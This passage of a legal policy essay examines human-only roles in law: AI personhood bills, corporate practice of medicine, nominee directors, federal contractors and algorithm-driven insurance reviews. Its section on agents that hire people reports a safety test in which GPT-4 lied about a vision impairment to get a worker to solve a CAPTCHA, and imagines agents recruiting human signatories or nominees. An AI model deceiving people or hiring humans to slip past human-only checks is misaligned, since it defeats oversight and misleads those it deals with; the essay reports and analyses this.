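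The rest of the bill is mostly about liability. According to News From The States, it aims to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence. The bill makes the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm the system causes. Parent companies are harder to hold liable, because the claimant must prove, for instance, that the parent deliberately underfunded a subsidiary, or that it directly controlled decisions about the AI while hiding behind layers of companies. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) also found that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. This is harmless, but it suggests that nobody checked the definitions against the duties.

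### A role defined as human

California's AB 2148, which the governor signed on 30 June 2026, is a single sentence. It defines both a public school employee and "a contractor performing services in a public school" to "mean a natural person". Its examples of employees include teachers, principals, counsellors and school nurses. GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026) has the full text.

The first half is well drafted. "Natural person" excludes companies and machines, and the list of job titles introduced by "including, but not limited to" makes it hard to argue that an "educator" can be software. A judge doesn't have to look for clues in the surrounding text, as judges did in the rulings on "author".

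The second half is much weaker, because most contractors are companies. A school that needs a speech therapist or a tutor will often sign with an agency, and an agency is not a natural person. There are at least three ways to read the clause:

- Schools may no longer contract with companies for services on site. The legislature can hardly have meant this, and the schools would surely have complained.
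- Companies may still do the work, but they are not "contractors" under the Education Code. That would be perverse, because any duty the code places on "contractors" would stop applying to the agencies.
- The people whom a company sends into the school must be human. This is almost certainly the intention, but the clause mentions only the contractor and not the contractor's workers.

A court would probably choose the third reading. The legislature could have made that reading explicit by requiring a natural person to perform any individual service, whoever employs them.

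Software creates a different gap, because the sentence in AB 2148 defines who counts as a teacher without requiring that a teacher do the teaching. An AI tutoring program licensed by a school is a product, not an employee. It may not be a "contractor performing services in a public school" either, especially if it runs in a data centre in another state. The seller is arguably a contractor, but it can reply that it supplies software and performs no services at the school. So the school could put 60 pupils in front of the program, with one human employee in the room to keep order, and AB 2148 would not prohibit this.

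According to the California Senate Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026), a staff analysis, the first version of the bill was much broader. It would have stopped employers in schools and higher education from requiring educators to use educational technology, and from relying on AI-generated information in employment decisions. Assemblymember Al Muratsuchi, who wrote the bill, narrowed it after objections about its effect on attendance systems, grading platforms and support for disabled pupils. Committee staff concluded that what remained "functions primarily as a statement of legislative intent". By then the committee had received no letters of opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, perhaps because the sentence would change so little.

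### An exclusion within named statutes

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, was considering a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, when an agenda item normally draws a handful. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, explains that a public affairs consultant sent them through a platform that generates messages with AI. District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three had never written to the agency. The board rejected the plan, and agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision.

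Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, responded to this and similar cases. It amends California's main laws on public records, open meetings, administrative procedure, environmental review and coastal planning so that "person", "member of the public" and "any other similar terms" for those who deal with government agencies exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The catch-all is sensible in old statutes that use several words for the same participant.

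The exclusion would not have stopped the emails, though, because a human consultant sent them in other people's names. Nobody had asked the air district to accept software as a member of the public. Committee staff wrote that no agency currently treats AI as a person, so "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have".

A separate section, added at the committee's suggestion, fits the facts better. It forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. The section sets no penalty of its own, and "knowingly" could excuse a client who never asked how a consultant collected the signatures. It is still the most useful part of the law for a drafter, because it bans pretending that a human was involved. The insurance rule could similarly forbid an insurer to tell a patient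 that a physician decided on a refusal when no physician did.

The law also lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to check for AI. These tools come from California's AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI developers to offer a free way to detect their own systems' output. The committee describes the tools as covering audio, images and video, but the air district received text.

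Another clause in SB 1159 deals with a risk that every narrow exclusion creates. If a legislature excludes AI from "person" in seven statutes, a lawyer can argue that it left AI inside "person" in all the others. The clause provides that the bill's changes do not imply this. It is well worth copying, but it is in the bill's opening section of findings, which does not become part of any code, so someone who looks up the Public Records Act will not see it.

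#### The objections and the amendments

Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, and both asked how an official would know whether a comment came from a human. Oakland Privacy noted that people may comment at local meetings under an alias, so checking could mean questioning people who have a right not to give their names. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could call a requester an AI and ignore the request. It also worried about reporters and researchers who use AI to send the same records request to agencies across the state. Both groups thought existing law was adequate because an agency can already ask someone to narrow an overly broad request.

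The committee proposed three amendments in June 2026. One added the ban on false representation, and another aligned the wording on detection tools with a related bill. The third, a savings clause, lets a natural person use AI for their own dealings with an agency, including through assistive technology for people with disabilities, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

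This answers the objection about disabled residents fairly well. It helps the researcher much less, because sending a request to several hundred agencies at once is not ordinary participation for anyone. The clause also protects only natural persons, although newspapers and campaign groups are among the most likely users of records laws. The amendments do not address the main complaint. Officials still have no test for deciding whether a participant is a machine, and the new sections contain no procedure for people whom an agency wrongly classifies as machines.

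#### Corporations as "nonhuman entities"

The amended section 7920.520 of the Public Records Act contradicts itself. Its first paragraph defines "person" to include any corporation, partnership, limited liability company, firm or association. The second excludes AI systems, autonomous agents, robots "or other nonhuman entities, whether physical or digital". A corporation is a nonhuman entity, so, read literally, the second paragraph bars a newspaper company from requesting records even though the first allows it to.

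A court would very likely side with the newspaper. Judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind, which here means machines. The findings also state that "person" refers to natural persons and "legally recognized entities". But an agency that wants to delay an awkward request now has a new argument for doing so.

The slip seems to be left over from an earlier draft. The California Legislature's Senate floor analysis, *SB 1159*, shows that "other nonhuman entities" applied to all the statutes then in the bill. Later amendments removed the phrase from the operative text everywhere except this section. SB 1159 repeats its exclusion in ten places, and it has other inconsistencies, such as "verification detection tool" in the environmental review section where the other sections have "disclosure verification tool". If the bill had used one definition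 with cross-references, the drafters would have had only one place to correct.

### Leaving consciousness out

Several of the personhood bills go beyond legal status. Ohio's would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" and forbid treating them as conscious or self-aware. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost objects that legislatures are declaring certainty about an unsettled scientific question. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the bills has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills, treats legal personhood and consciousness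 as separate issues. It concludes that legislators should hold off on banning legal personhood, which has possible benefits and drawbacks, and that declaring AI non-conscious is especially unwise because no statute can settle the matter.

Rost overstates the case by describing every such law as permanently closing the question. A legislature can repeal a statute, and the operative texts in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah do not mention consciousness. But the objection to the Ohio wording seems right, and a human-only rule does not need that wording. A patient needs a physician who can catch the agent's mistakes and answer for the decision, whether or not the agent has feelings.

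The findings in California's SB 1159 state that the state's transparency laws presuppose participants with "consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment" and that AI systems lack them. Corporations aren't conscious either, and most of the same laws expressly include them. The findings give a much better reason a few lines earlier, which is that software can send more comments and requests than any agency can read. Relying on the claim about consciousness gives opponents something to dispute in court and gains the drafter nothing that the practical reason doesn't already provide.

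### A model definition

For the insurance rule, a definition could be as short as this:

> "Reviewing physician" means a natural person who holds a current licence to practise medicine in this state. No organisation, machine or software can be a reviewing physician. This section does not imply that a machine or software is a person under any other law.

The reasons for the wording are as follows:

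- "Reviewing physician" is a title that the rest of the rule must repeat exactly. If the duty falls on a "reviewer" or a "clinician", the definition doesn't apply to it. A new rule can use one term throughout and has no need of California's "any other similar terms".
- "Means" closes the definition. "Includes" would leave room for a court to add something else.
- "Natural person" excludes companies and machines together, and it doesn't rest on a presumption, as "individual" does.
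- "Who holds a current licence" attaches the qualification to the same human being, whom anyone can then look up in the register.
- "No organisation, machine or software" is strictly redundant. It is there because a judge once compared "inventor" to "dishwasher", and because excluding AI alone would leave the company. Naming each thing avoids "nonhuman entities".
- "Software" is broader than "artificial intelligence". SB 1159 defines AI as a system that can "infer" how to produce its outputs, and an insurer whose program follows fixed rules could argue that it infers nothing.
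- "Can be" applies whether or not anybody has made an appointment, which is where Ohio's voiding clause falls short.
- The last sentence is California's clause against inferences, moved into the body of the rule where readers will find it.

The definition doesn't forbid physicians to use software, so it needs no savings clause to allow it. Any rule about their use of software belongs with the duty to decide. The definition also avoids the word "contractor", because it covers any physician who is a natural person with a licence, whether they work for the insurer or come through an agency.

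## How organisations have met human-only rules through contractors, subsidiaries and nominees

A definition like that keeps companies and software out of the role, but it doesn't stop an organisation from appointing a licensed physician and then arranging for somebody else to control what the physician does. Organisations did this in medicine, on company boards, in government and in insurance long before AI agents existed. The techniques carry over easily to AI agents, because a contract that lets a management company run a doctor's practice also lets the company's software run it.

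### Doctors who own a practice in name

Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia ban the corporate practice of medicine, according to The Hospitalist. The bans vary and have exceptions, but in general only doctors may own a medical practice, and an ordinary company may not employ doctors to treat patients. The California Attorney General (2026) gave two reasons in a brief to the state's Court of Appeal: licensing depends on personal qualification, responsibility and punishment, which don't fit a company, and a doctor who answers to a commercial owner has divided loyalties.

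In 1938 a company accused of breaking the ban on companies practising medicine told the California Supreme Court that it only supplied competent physicians and paid them as independent contractors. The court dismissed this as a "technical distinction". The doctors' loyalties were just as divided however the company paid them.

Companies now arrange this more carefully. A company that wants to run a chain of clinics sets up a management services organisation, which may lawfully handle the business side of a medical practice. A separate professional corporation employs the doctors and treats the patients, and a licensed doctor owns its shares, as the rule requires. The industry calls this owner the "friendly" physician, since the management company usually picked them. Three contract terms then give the management company control of the practice.

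Under the management agreement, a management company runs the practice. Chapman and Cutler's *Management Service Organizations*, a law firm's guide, describes a long-term agreement under which the company charges a fee and typically covers every cost except the doctors' pay, benefits and malpractice insurance. It may also buy the equipment and the office space. If the fee takes everything left after the doctors' pay, the practice never makes a profit, and its owner has little reason to care who runs it.

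A share-transfer restriction stops the owner from selling to anyone the management company hasn't approved, and related terms can restrict ownership much further. The IRS's *Entities engaged in the corporate practice of medicine* lists terms found in practices tied to tax-exempt parent organisations. The parent approves the voting of every share in advance, initiates any election or removal of directors, chooses who receives the stock next and keeps its value nominal. The doctor owns the shares but can't vote or transfer them without the parent's approval, or profit from them.

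The third term is a right to replace the owner. In the version the California Attorney General describes, the management company can end its contract with the doctor at any time, and the doctor's shares then pass to another licensed doctor of its choice. Other agreements allow the transfer only after certain events. The National Law Review lists death, disability, a lost licence and a felony conviction among the usual triggers. These are hard to object to, but the triggers often also include the end of the management agreement in some circumstances, so a doctor who dismisses the management company may lose the practice.

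None of these terms mentions a diagnosis or a treatment. The Attorney General argues that they don't have to, because owners who know the company can remove them at will are under pressure even if it never does. That seems correct, and it applies to any human-only role, because whoever can dismiss the human without giving a reason has a good deal of control over the human's decisions.

#### How common the arrangement is

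*The Corporate Backdoor to Medicine* (Rooke-Ley, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 80 percent of American doctors work for or are affiliated with hospitals, health systems or other corporate entities. Hospitals and health systems own 28.4 percent of practices, and other companies, such as private equity firms and insurers, own 30.1 percent. Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, reportedly uses management companies to employ or affiliate with a tenth of all doctors. In early 2026, hospitals or companies employed 82 percent of doctors, according to Medical Economics (2026).

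These figures measure how much of medicine has a corporate parent, but not how many practices have an owner in name only. There may be no count of those, because governments collect little data on who owns or manages practices. Rooke-Ley and colleagues find that every state permits some form of the workaround.

#### What happened in court

Courts have seldom had to rule on the structure. In California, the American Academy of Emergency Medicine Physician Group, which had managed a hospital's emergency doctors, sued Envision Healthcare, a national staffing company that the private equity firm KKR had bought in 2018. The group's *First Amended Complaint* (2022) alleged that Envision made its own executives or "straw-man" doctors the owners of practices, and bound them to sell on request for a nominal sum. The group believed that one Envision executive was an officer of more than a hundred affiliates.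 It also alleged that none of the corporate officers of three California practices held a California medical licence.

Envision argued that its management arm provided only "non-medical business services", according to The Source on Healthcare. In May 2022, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Envision withdrew from California before a final ruling, so the court never decided whether the arrangement was legal.

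In *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA ART* (2024), a Los Angeles trial court found that the defendants had practised medicine without a licence, because a succession agreement let them move control of a practice "from a doctor they disagreed with to a doctor of their choosing" (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *California AG challenges the enforceability of succession agreements in CPOM models*, 2026). Both sides asked for a more permissive test on appeal, which is partly why the Attorney General intervened to defend the trial court's.

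The California Medical Association was less categorical than the state's Attorney General. It wanted courts to look at the facts of each arrangement, according to Nixon Peabody's *California Medical Association amicus brief urges CPOM analysis of friendly PC structures* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *California Attorney General Blasts "Share Transfer Restriction Agreements" in Friendly PC Model* (2026) points out that the Attorney General did not condemn every right to replace an owner, and that one that applies only on death, disability or a serious breach might be reasonable. The law firm Benesch said no court had ever directly decided the underlying question of whether the bare right to replace the owner is unlawful. The appeal was still pending in spring 2026.

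Oregon's Senate Bill 951, enacted in 2025, forbids management companies from exercising de facto control over a medical practice in ways that affect clinical care. It also bars doctors on the management company's payroll from owning a majority of the practice. The law took effect in January 2026 for companies and practices formed after June 2025, according to *State Spotlight* from Georgetown's Center on Health Insurance Reforms.

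A month later, the hospital network PeaceHealth told Eugene Emergency Physicians that a Georgia company, ApolloMD, would replace it. The local group had staffed PeaceHealth's emergency departments for 35 years. ApolloMD couldn't provide the care itself, so a new practice, Lane Emergency Physicians, would. Eugene Emergency Physicians' *Complaint* (2026) alleged that ApolloMD's agent registered the new practice on the day PeaceHealth announced the change. The practice's sole owner, manager and employee was a doctor who lived in another state and had no Oregon licence. He had often worked as a medical director for ApolloMD, which had once named him its medical director of the year.

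At the hearings, witnesses said that ApolloMD and the new practice had no written contracts, whereas in California the contracts had been the evidence of control. *Federal judge in Eugene says ApolloMD officials were dishonest under oath* (Eckert, 2026) reports that Judge Mustafa Kasubhai called the arrangement "a handshake and a wink" and thought the missing paperwork had let ApolloMD conceal its control. An executive at the hospital had testified that ApolloMD had a "playbook" for running emergency departments. The judge reasoned that if the doctors were following that playbook, ApolloMD was directing them as a coach would.

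He also called the setup a "shell game" and said he believed ApolloMD's chief executive and the practice's owner had lied under oath (Lookout Eugene-Springfield, *PeaceHealth ER case shows that Oregon's new medical law has teeth*, 2026). PeaceHealth and the local doctors reached an agreement two days later. PeaceHealth said it would negotiate a new three-year contract with them (Eckert, *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan*, 2026).

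The case has limited weight as precedent because the judge's findings were oral, he made them while considering a temporary order, and the parties settled before any formal opinion. He insisted, however, that the findings were part of the record. He also said that there are lawful ways to run a management company in Oregon, which ApolloMD had not used. Members of Congress have since proposed a national ban on corporate control of medical practices, in a bill from October 2026 (Legal 500's *Proposed Federal Legislation Would Significantly Expand Corporate Practice Of Medicine Restrictions Nationwide* (2026)).

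### Directors who leave the directing to others

Company law has a simpler human-only rule for directors. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director, so companies can fill the other seats. Parliament passed a much broader ban on corporate directors in 2015, but ten years later ministers had not brought it into force.

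Both rules are about who sits on the board. A nominee director satisfies them by lending a name and signing what the real owner sends. The best-known British examples come from Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 residents. Andrew Edwards, who reviewed the islands' financial regulation for the British government in 1998, estimated that people on Sark held perhaps 15,000 directorships. Three people appeared to hold between 1,600 and 3,000 each, which is more companies than anyone could supervise, and the clients weren't paying them for supervision.

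All of those directors were human, so a stricter definition would have changed nothing. Courts dealt with the problem through directors' duties. In 1999 the High Court in London disqualified a Sark resident who had held well over a thousand directorships, because he had left the running of the company in question entirely to others. Nominee directors are lawful in Britain, but they owe the company the same duties as any other director. The weakness of relying on these duties is that a court usually examines a director's conduct only after the company has failed and somebody has lost money.

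When one company serves as the director of another, the person who makes the decisions may not count as a director in law. In a 2010 UK Supreme Court case, Mr Holland was a director of a company that was the only director of 42 others. The 42 companies paid dividends they could not afford and became insolvent owing tax. The tax authority tried to recover the money from Holland, who had made the decisions in practice. The court held by three to two that he was not a director of the 42 companies, because everything he did was within his role as a director of the company above them. Lord Walker, dissenting, warned that this would make it easier to use artificial structures to escape responsibility.

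The structure in Holland's case predates the rule that one director must be human. Such a company would now have to add a human director, but it could appoint a relative or a paid nominee instead of Holland, who could go on making the decisions from the company above.

Since November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity. This is stricter than the patent office's practice of accepting an inventor's name without checking that the person exists. But the check confirms only that a person with that name exists, and nobody doubted that the nominee directors on Sark were real people.

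An AI agent could take the place of the client who instructs the nominee. Under British law, a person outside the board whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow is a "shadow director". Software is probably not a person, so the agent would not qualify, but whoever configured it might if a court treated the agent's instructions as theirs.

#### A company with no human in it

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that a founder could leave a limited liability company with no human members at all. His argument concerns the membership of such companies, which are more flexible than corporations and don't need a board. It goes in steps:

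1. A founder forms the company and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder leaves, and nobody takes their place.
4. A uniform act that many states have copied dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that an operating agreement can override, because the act does not list it among the terms that members may not change.
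5. The company continues to own property and sign contracts, as the software directs.

If a state closed this route, Bayern suggested using two companies that each own the other.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI regulation, replied that Bayern reads the statutes too literally and that courts would not let a gap in a list produce a result no legislature intended. The fourth step is also awkward, because an operating agreement is an agreement among the members, and it's not obvious what keeps it in force once there are no members. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought Bayern was broadly right and that the problem would be hard to fix, because states and countries compete to register companies and a founder could choose the most permissive jurisdiction.

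No court seems to have ruled on such a company, so the dispute is still theoretical. The 90-day period is most plausibly meant as time to find a new member after the last one dies, which favours Scherer. The dispute is also of limited importance for human-only roles. A company without members could own an insurer's claims contractor, but an ordinary company already can, and an organisation that needs a human name can get a nominee with much less trouble.

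### Officials who approve what contractors write

The US government has its own human-only rule, though its purpose is to keep decisions with public employees rather than private ones. A 1998 statute defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Awarding contracts and deciding policy are standard examples. Contractors may do supporting work, such as collecting information, setting out options and writing drafts.

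In practice, contractors who support officials can end up doing most of the work. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined 117 statements of work for professional services at the Department of Homeland Security. More than half covered services that closely supported inherently governmental functions, including policy development and help with buying goods and services. The auditors looked at nine contracts in detail and found that officials had generally not assessed the risk that the contractor's judgment would replace the government's. A year later, the same agency found that contractors made up 42 percent of the contract specialists at one Army contracting centre, where officials still signed the contracts.

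This arrangement was mostly lawful, and the auditors asked for better oversight rather than an end to it. The officials held real posts and had the authority to refuse, but they often lacked staff of their own who knew enough to disagree with the contractor.

The White House's procurement office set out a useful test for this in a 2011 policy letter. A contractor's role goes too far if its involvement is so extensive, or its draft so close to the finished product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. The test measures how much was left for the human to decide. The claims agent in the insurance example, which writes the complete refusal letter with reasons, would have trouble passing. But the policy letter leaves each agency to judge its own contractors, and an agency that has failed to keep enough expert staff is poorly placed to notice when they pre-empt its decisions.

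### Insurance reviews at a subsidiary

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, a form of the federal health programme for older people. Before a plan refuses coverage on grounds of medical necessity, federal rules require a physician or another health professional with the right expertise to review the decision. The insurer doesn't have to employ that reviewer directly, and large insurers often give the work to specialist companies, some of which they own.

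#### naviHealth

UnitedHealth bought one of these companies, naviHealth, in May 2020 for over $1 billion. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected. UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as a guide.

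Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the software overrode the patients' own doctors and that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the software's projections. Some patients had to pay up to $70,000 themselves to continue their care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. If the allegations are true, the clinicians who held the reviewing role had about as little freedom as a friendly physician, because their employer could control them through a performance target without needing a contract clause.

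A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusals of care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent of requests in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while naviHealth took on more of the reviews. The timing suggests a link, but the figures can't show whether the software, the targets or a change in coverage policy caused the rise.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealthcare's own documents, which told members that physicians and clinical staff made the decisions. The families therefore seek to hold the insurer to that description, rather than directly enforce the federal rule on who must review a refusal. This supports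 forbidding insurers to tell patients that a physician decided when none did, although UnitedHealthcare maintains that its clinicians do decide.

The court had not ruled on the merits of the case by late summer 2026. In March a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting six of the families' seven categories of request in whole or in part (Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). By then naviHealth had been renamed Home & Community Care. On 10 August, more than a year after the deadline for changes, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted (UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026)). The families replied that UnitedHealth had known since the original complaint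 that they were seeking damages for overpaying for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)).

Litigation took more than two years to produce an order for documents that might show how much the reviewers decided for themselves. A regulator with a right to inspect those records could presumably have obtained them much sooner.

#### eviCore

EviCore reviews doctors' requests for treatment approval on behalf of many insurers. It belongs to Cigna, which has faced separate accusations that its own doctors signed refusals in batches. In October 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of eviCore's review process. An algorithm estimates how likely each request is to be approved. It can approve requests by itself, and it sends the others to nurses and doctors. Former employees said the company could adjust the threshold for automatic approval, which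 some insiders called "the dial", to send more requests to human reviewers, and more reviews led to more refusals.

EviCore answered that it aims for safe and necessary care, and that its software never refuses anything because a clinician makes every decision to deny. Both accounts can be true. A rule that only a physician may refuse a claim does not regulate who or what selects the files for review. Even if every physician reads every file with care, a company that wants more refusals can comply with the rule and still send its physicians more borderline cases, without influencing any single decision.

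An independent, competent physician can satisfy a human-only rule while an AI agent decides which patients see one. This gap is more serious for AI agents than the use of nominees, because it requires no pretence.

### Agents that hire people

In all these cases, people in an organisation looked for a human who would put their name to its work. An AI agent that needs an identity, a physical presence or a signature could itself look for a human to provide it.

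The earliest documented example is from a safety test in which an AI model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep software out and a human-only rule of a sort. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the group now called METR tested whether the model could acquire resources on its own. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with the puzzle. The worker asked whether the sender was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had set up the test and carried out some of the steps for the model, so the test showed persuasion more than independent action.

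A site called RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, has made it easier for AI agents to hire people for errands and other physical tasks. An agent can lawfully pay someone to collect a parcel or photograph a building.

Harmful arrangements of this kind are also documented, though with humans rather than AI agents in control. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers use stolen American identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the employers' laptops running in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The Justice Department put the scheme's revenue at over $17 million. The employers had checked that they were hiring the kind of person they wanted, but an address and plausible documents were enough to pass the checks.

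An AI agent could in principle use the same services. It might pay a licensed physician a small fee for each refusal letter signed, or recruit a nominee director for a company it runs. There seems to be no public record of an agent doing either on its own initiative. For now, it is more likely that a business would instruct its agent to find the cheapest qualified signatory, and the business would then be responsible in the ordinary way. If nobody gave the instruction, the human who signed may be the only person a regulator can easily find, which is another reason to make the signatory's own duties clear.

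### Which structures survived

The results so far are mixed:

| Role | Holder in name | Where control lay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a California practice | A licensed doctor | A company that could replace the doctor at will | Trial court found unlicensed practice in 2024; appeal pending in spring 2026 |
| Owner of an Oregon practice | A doctor from another state | The staffing company, in the judge's view | Oral findings against the company, then a settlement |
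| Director of a British company | A nominee | The client who sent instructions | Lawful to appoint, but courts can disqualify a nominee who does nothing |
| US federal official | A government employee | Partly the contractor who wrote the drafts | Generally lawful; auditors criticised the oversight |
| Reviewer of Medicare Advantage refusals | A clinician | The software and its targets, according to the plaintiffs | No ruling on the merits |

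The structures that survived mostly faced rules about status, such as a requirement that a doctor own the practice or that one director be a natural person. An organisation can quickly arrange to meet such a rule and prove it with a share register or a passport. Rules about control caused more trouble. California's courts ask whether an outsider "exercises or has retained the right to exercise control" over a doctor's practice, so a power to replace the owner can be enough even if the outsider never uses it. Oregon's statute uses the words "de facto control", which covered an arrangement with no contracts to examine.

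A drafter probably wants both "retained the right" and "de facto", because they cover different arrangements. "Retained the right" can be checked against the written terms before anybody has been harmed, but an organisation can avoid it by writing nothing down. "De facto" covers unwritten agreements, but it requires a factual inquiry, which in Oregon took nearly 30 hours of hearings and depended on a judge who didn't believe the witnesses.

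Control tests are also less predictable. A management company that does the billing has some influence over any practice, and even an honest one may not know in advance how much is too much. Oregon responded by adding a few flat prohibitions, such as the one on paying the practice's majority owner, which a lawyer can check without deciding who controlled the practice. The equivalent for the insurance rule would be bans on tying the reviewing physician's pay to the number or rate of refusals and on dismissing a physician for disagreeing with the software. Neither ban would have stopped eviCore's dial, which only affected which patients' files the physicians saw.

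## Making the rule follow the work to contractors and affiliates

Even a strict ban on paying physicians for each refusal achieves little if it binds only insurers and a contractor employs the physicians. A drafter can extend the rule to the contractor in at least five ways, which differ mainly in who is liable and how much a patient or regulator must prove. A good rule will probably combine several.

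### Treating the contractor's output as the decision

A rule can say that whoever produces a decisive recommendation has made the decision:

> If an insurer refuses a claim largely because of a score, recommendation or draft from a contractor or software, that contractor or software decided the claim. A court must presume that the insurer refused the claim largely because of that output unless the insurer proves otherwise.

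A software company can't be a reviewing physician, so a refusal that rested largely on its output would break the rule even if a physician at the insurer signed it.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result by interpretation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and requested that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

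Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. How much human involvement takes a decision outside "solely" is a separate problem. The dispute here was about which act was the decision, and the Court reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its wording covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects. That is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
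2. SCHUFA undisputedly produced the score by automated means.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected the applicant.

When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The GDPR forbids such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

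The Court supported this by pointing out that if the score were mere preparation, SCHUFA would escape the safeguards and applicants could not demand an explanation from it. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. An insurer and its claims contractor could divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way. The Court also looked for automation at the point where SCHUFA produced the score, so on its reasoning the result would have been the same if a bank clerk had read the score and typed the refusal.

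Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that a score is not obviously a decision, and that the Court had relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Later claimants have had to show how a lender behaved in their own case, and have had trouble doing so.

German courts disagree about how much a claimant must prove, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. A court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that the score would determine the outcome. One in Bayreuth presumed that lenders rely on SCHUFA's scores, required SCHUFA to prove otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. Appeal courts have been stricter. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) held that a mere possibility of influence is not enough. OLG München's *Kein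 Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025) added that a score has no effect on anyone until a third party learns of it.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took the strict view in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he wanted the credit agency to explain it. A lower court sided with him because the agency's customers generally treated its scores as decisive. The higher court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about him.

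Regulators have still used the SCHUFA ruling. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*. The ruling may soon have less effect in Germany, because the legislature there has been working on a law that would expressly authorise credit scoring.

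Patients would find reliance at least as hard to prove, so the sample clause follows the Bayreuth court and makes the insurer disprove it. The insurer could do so with records of how often its physicians departed from the recommendation and why. The agreement rate alone is weak evidence, because an accurate tool and an inattentive physician can both produce 98 percent agreement. The clause could even encourage an insurer with a good tool to have its physicians disagree occasionally just to lower that rate.

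### Keeping the insurer liable

A simpler approach is to regulate only the insurer and make it liable for whatever the contractor does. A business that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence, unless the duty involved is non-delegable. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a motorist's brakes failed because a mechanic had overhauled them badly. She had no reason to suspect a fault, but the California Supreme Court held her liable for the collision because the duty to keep a car's brakes in order was non-delegable.

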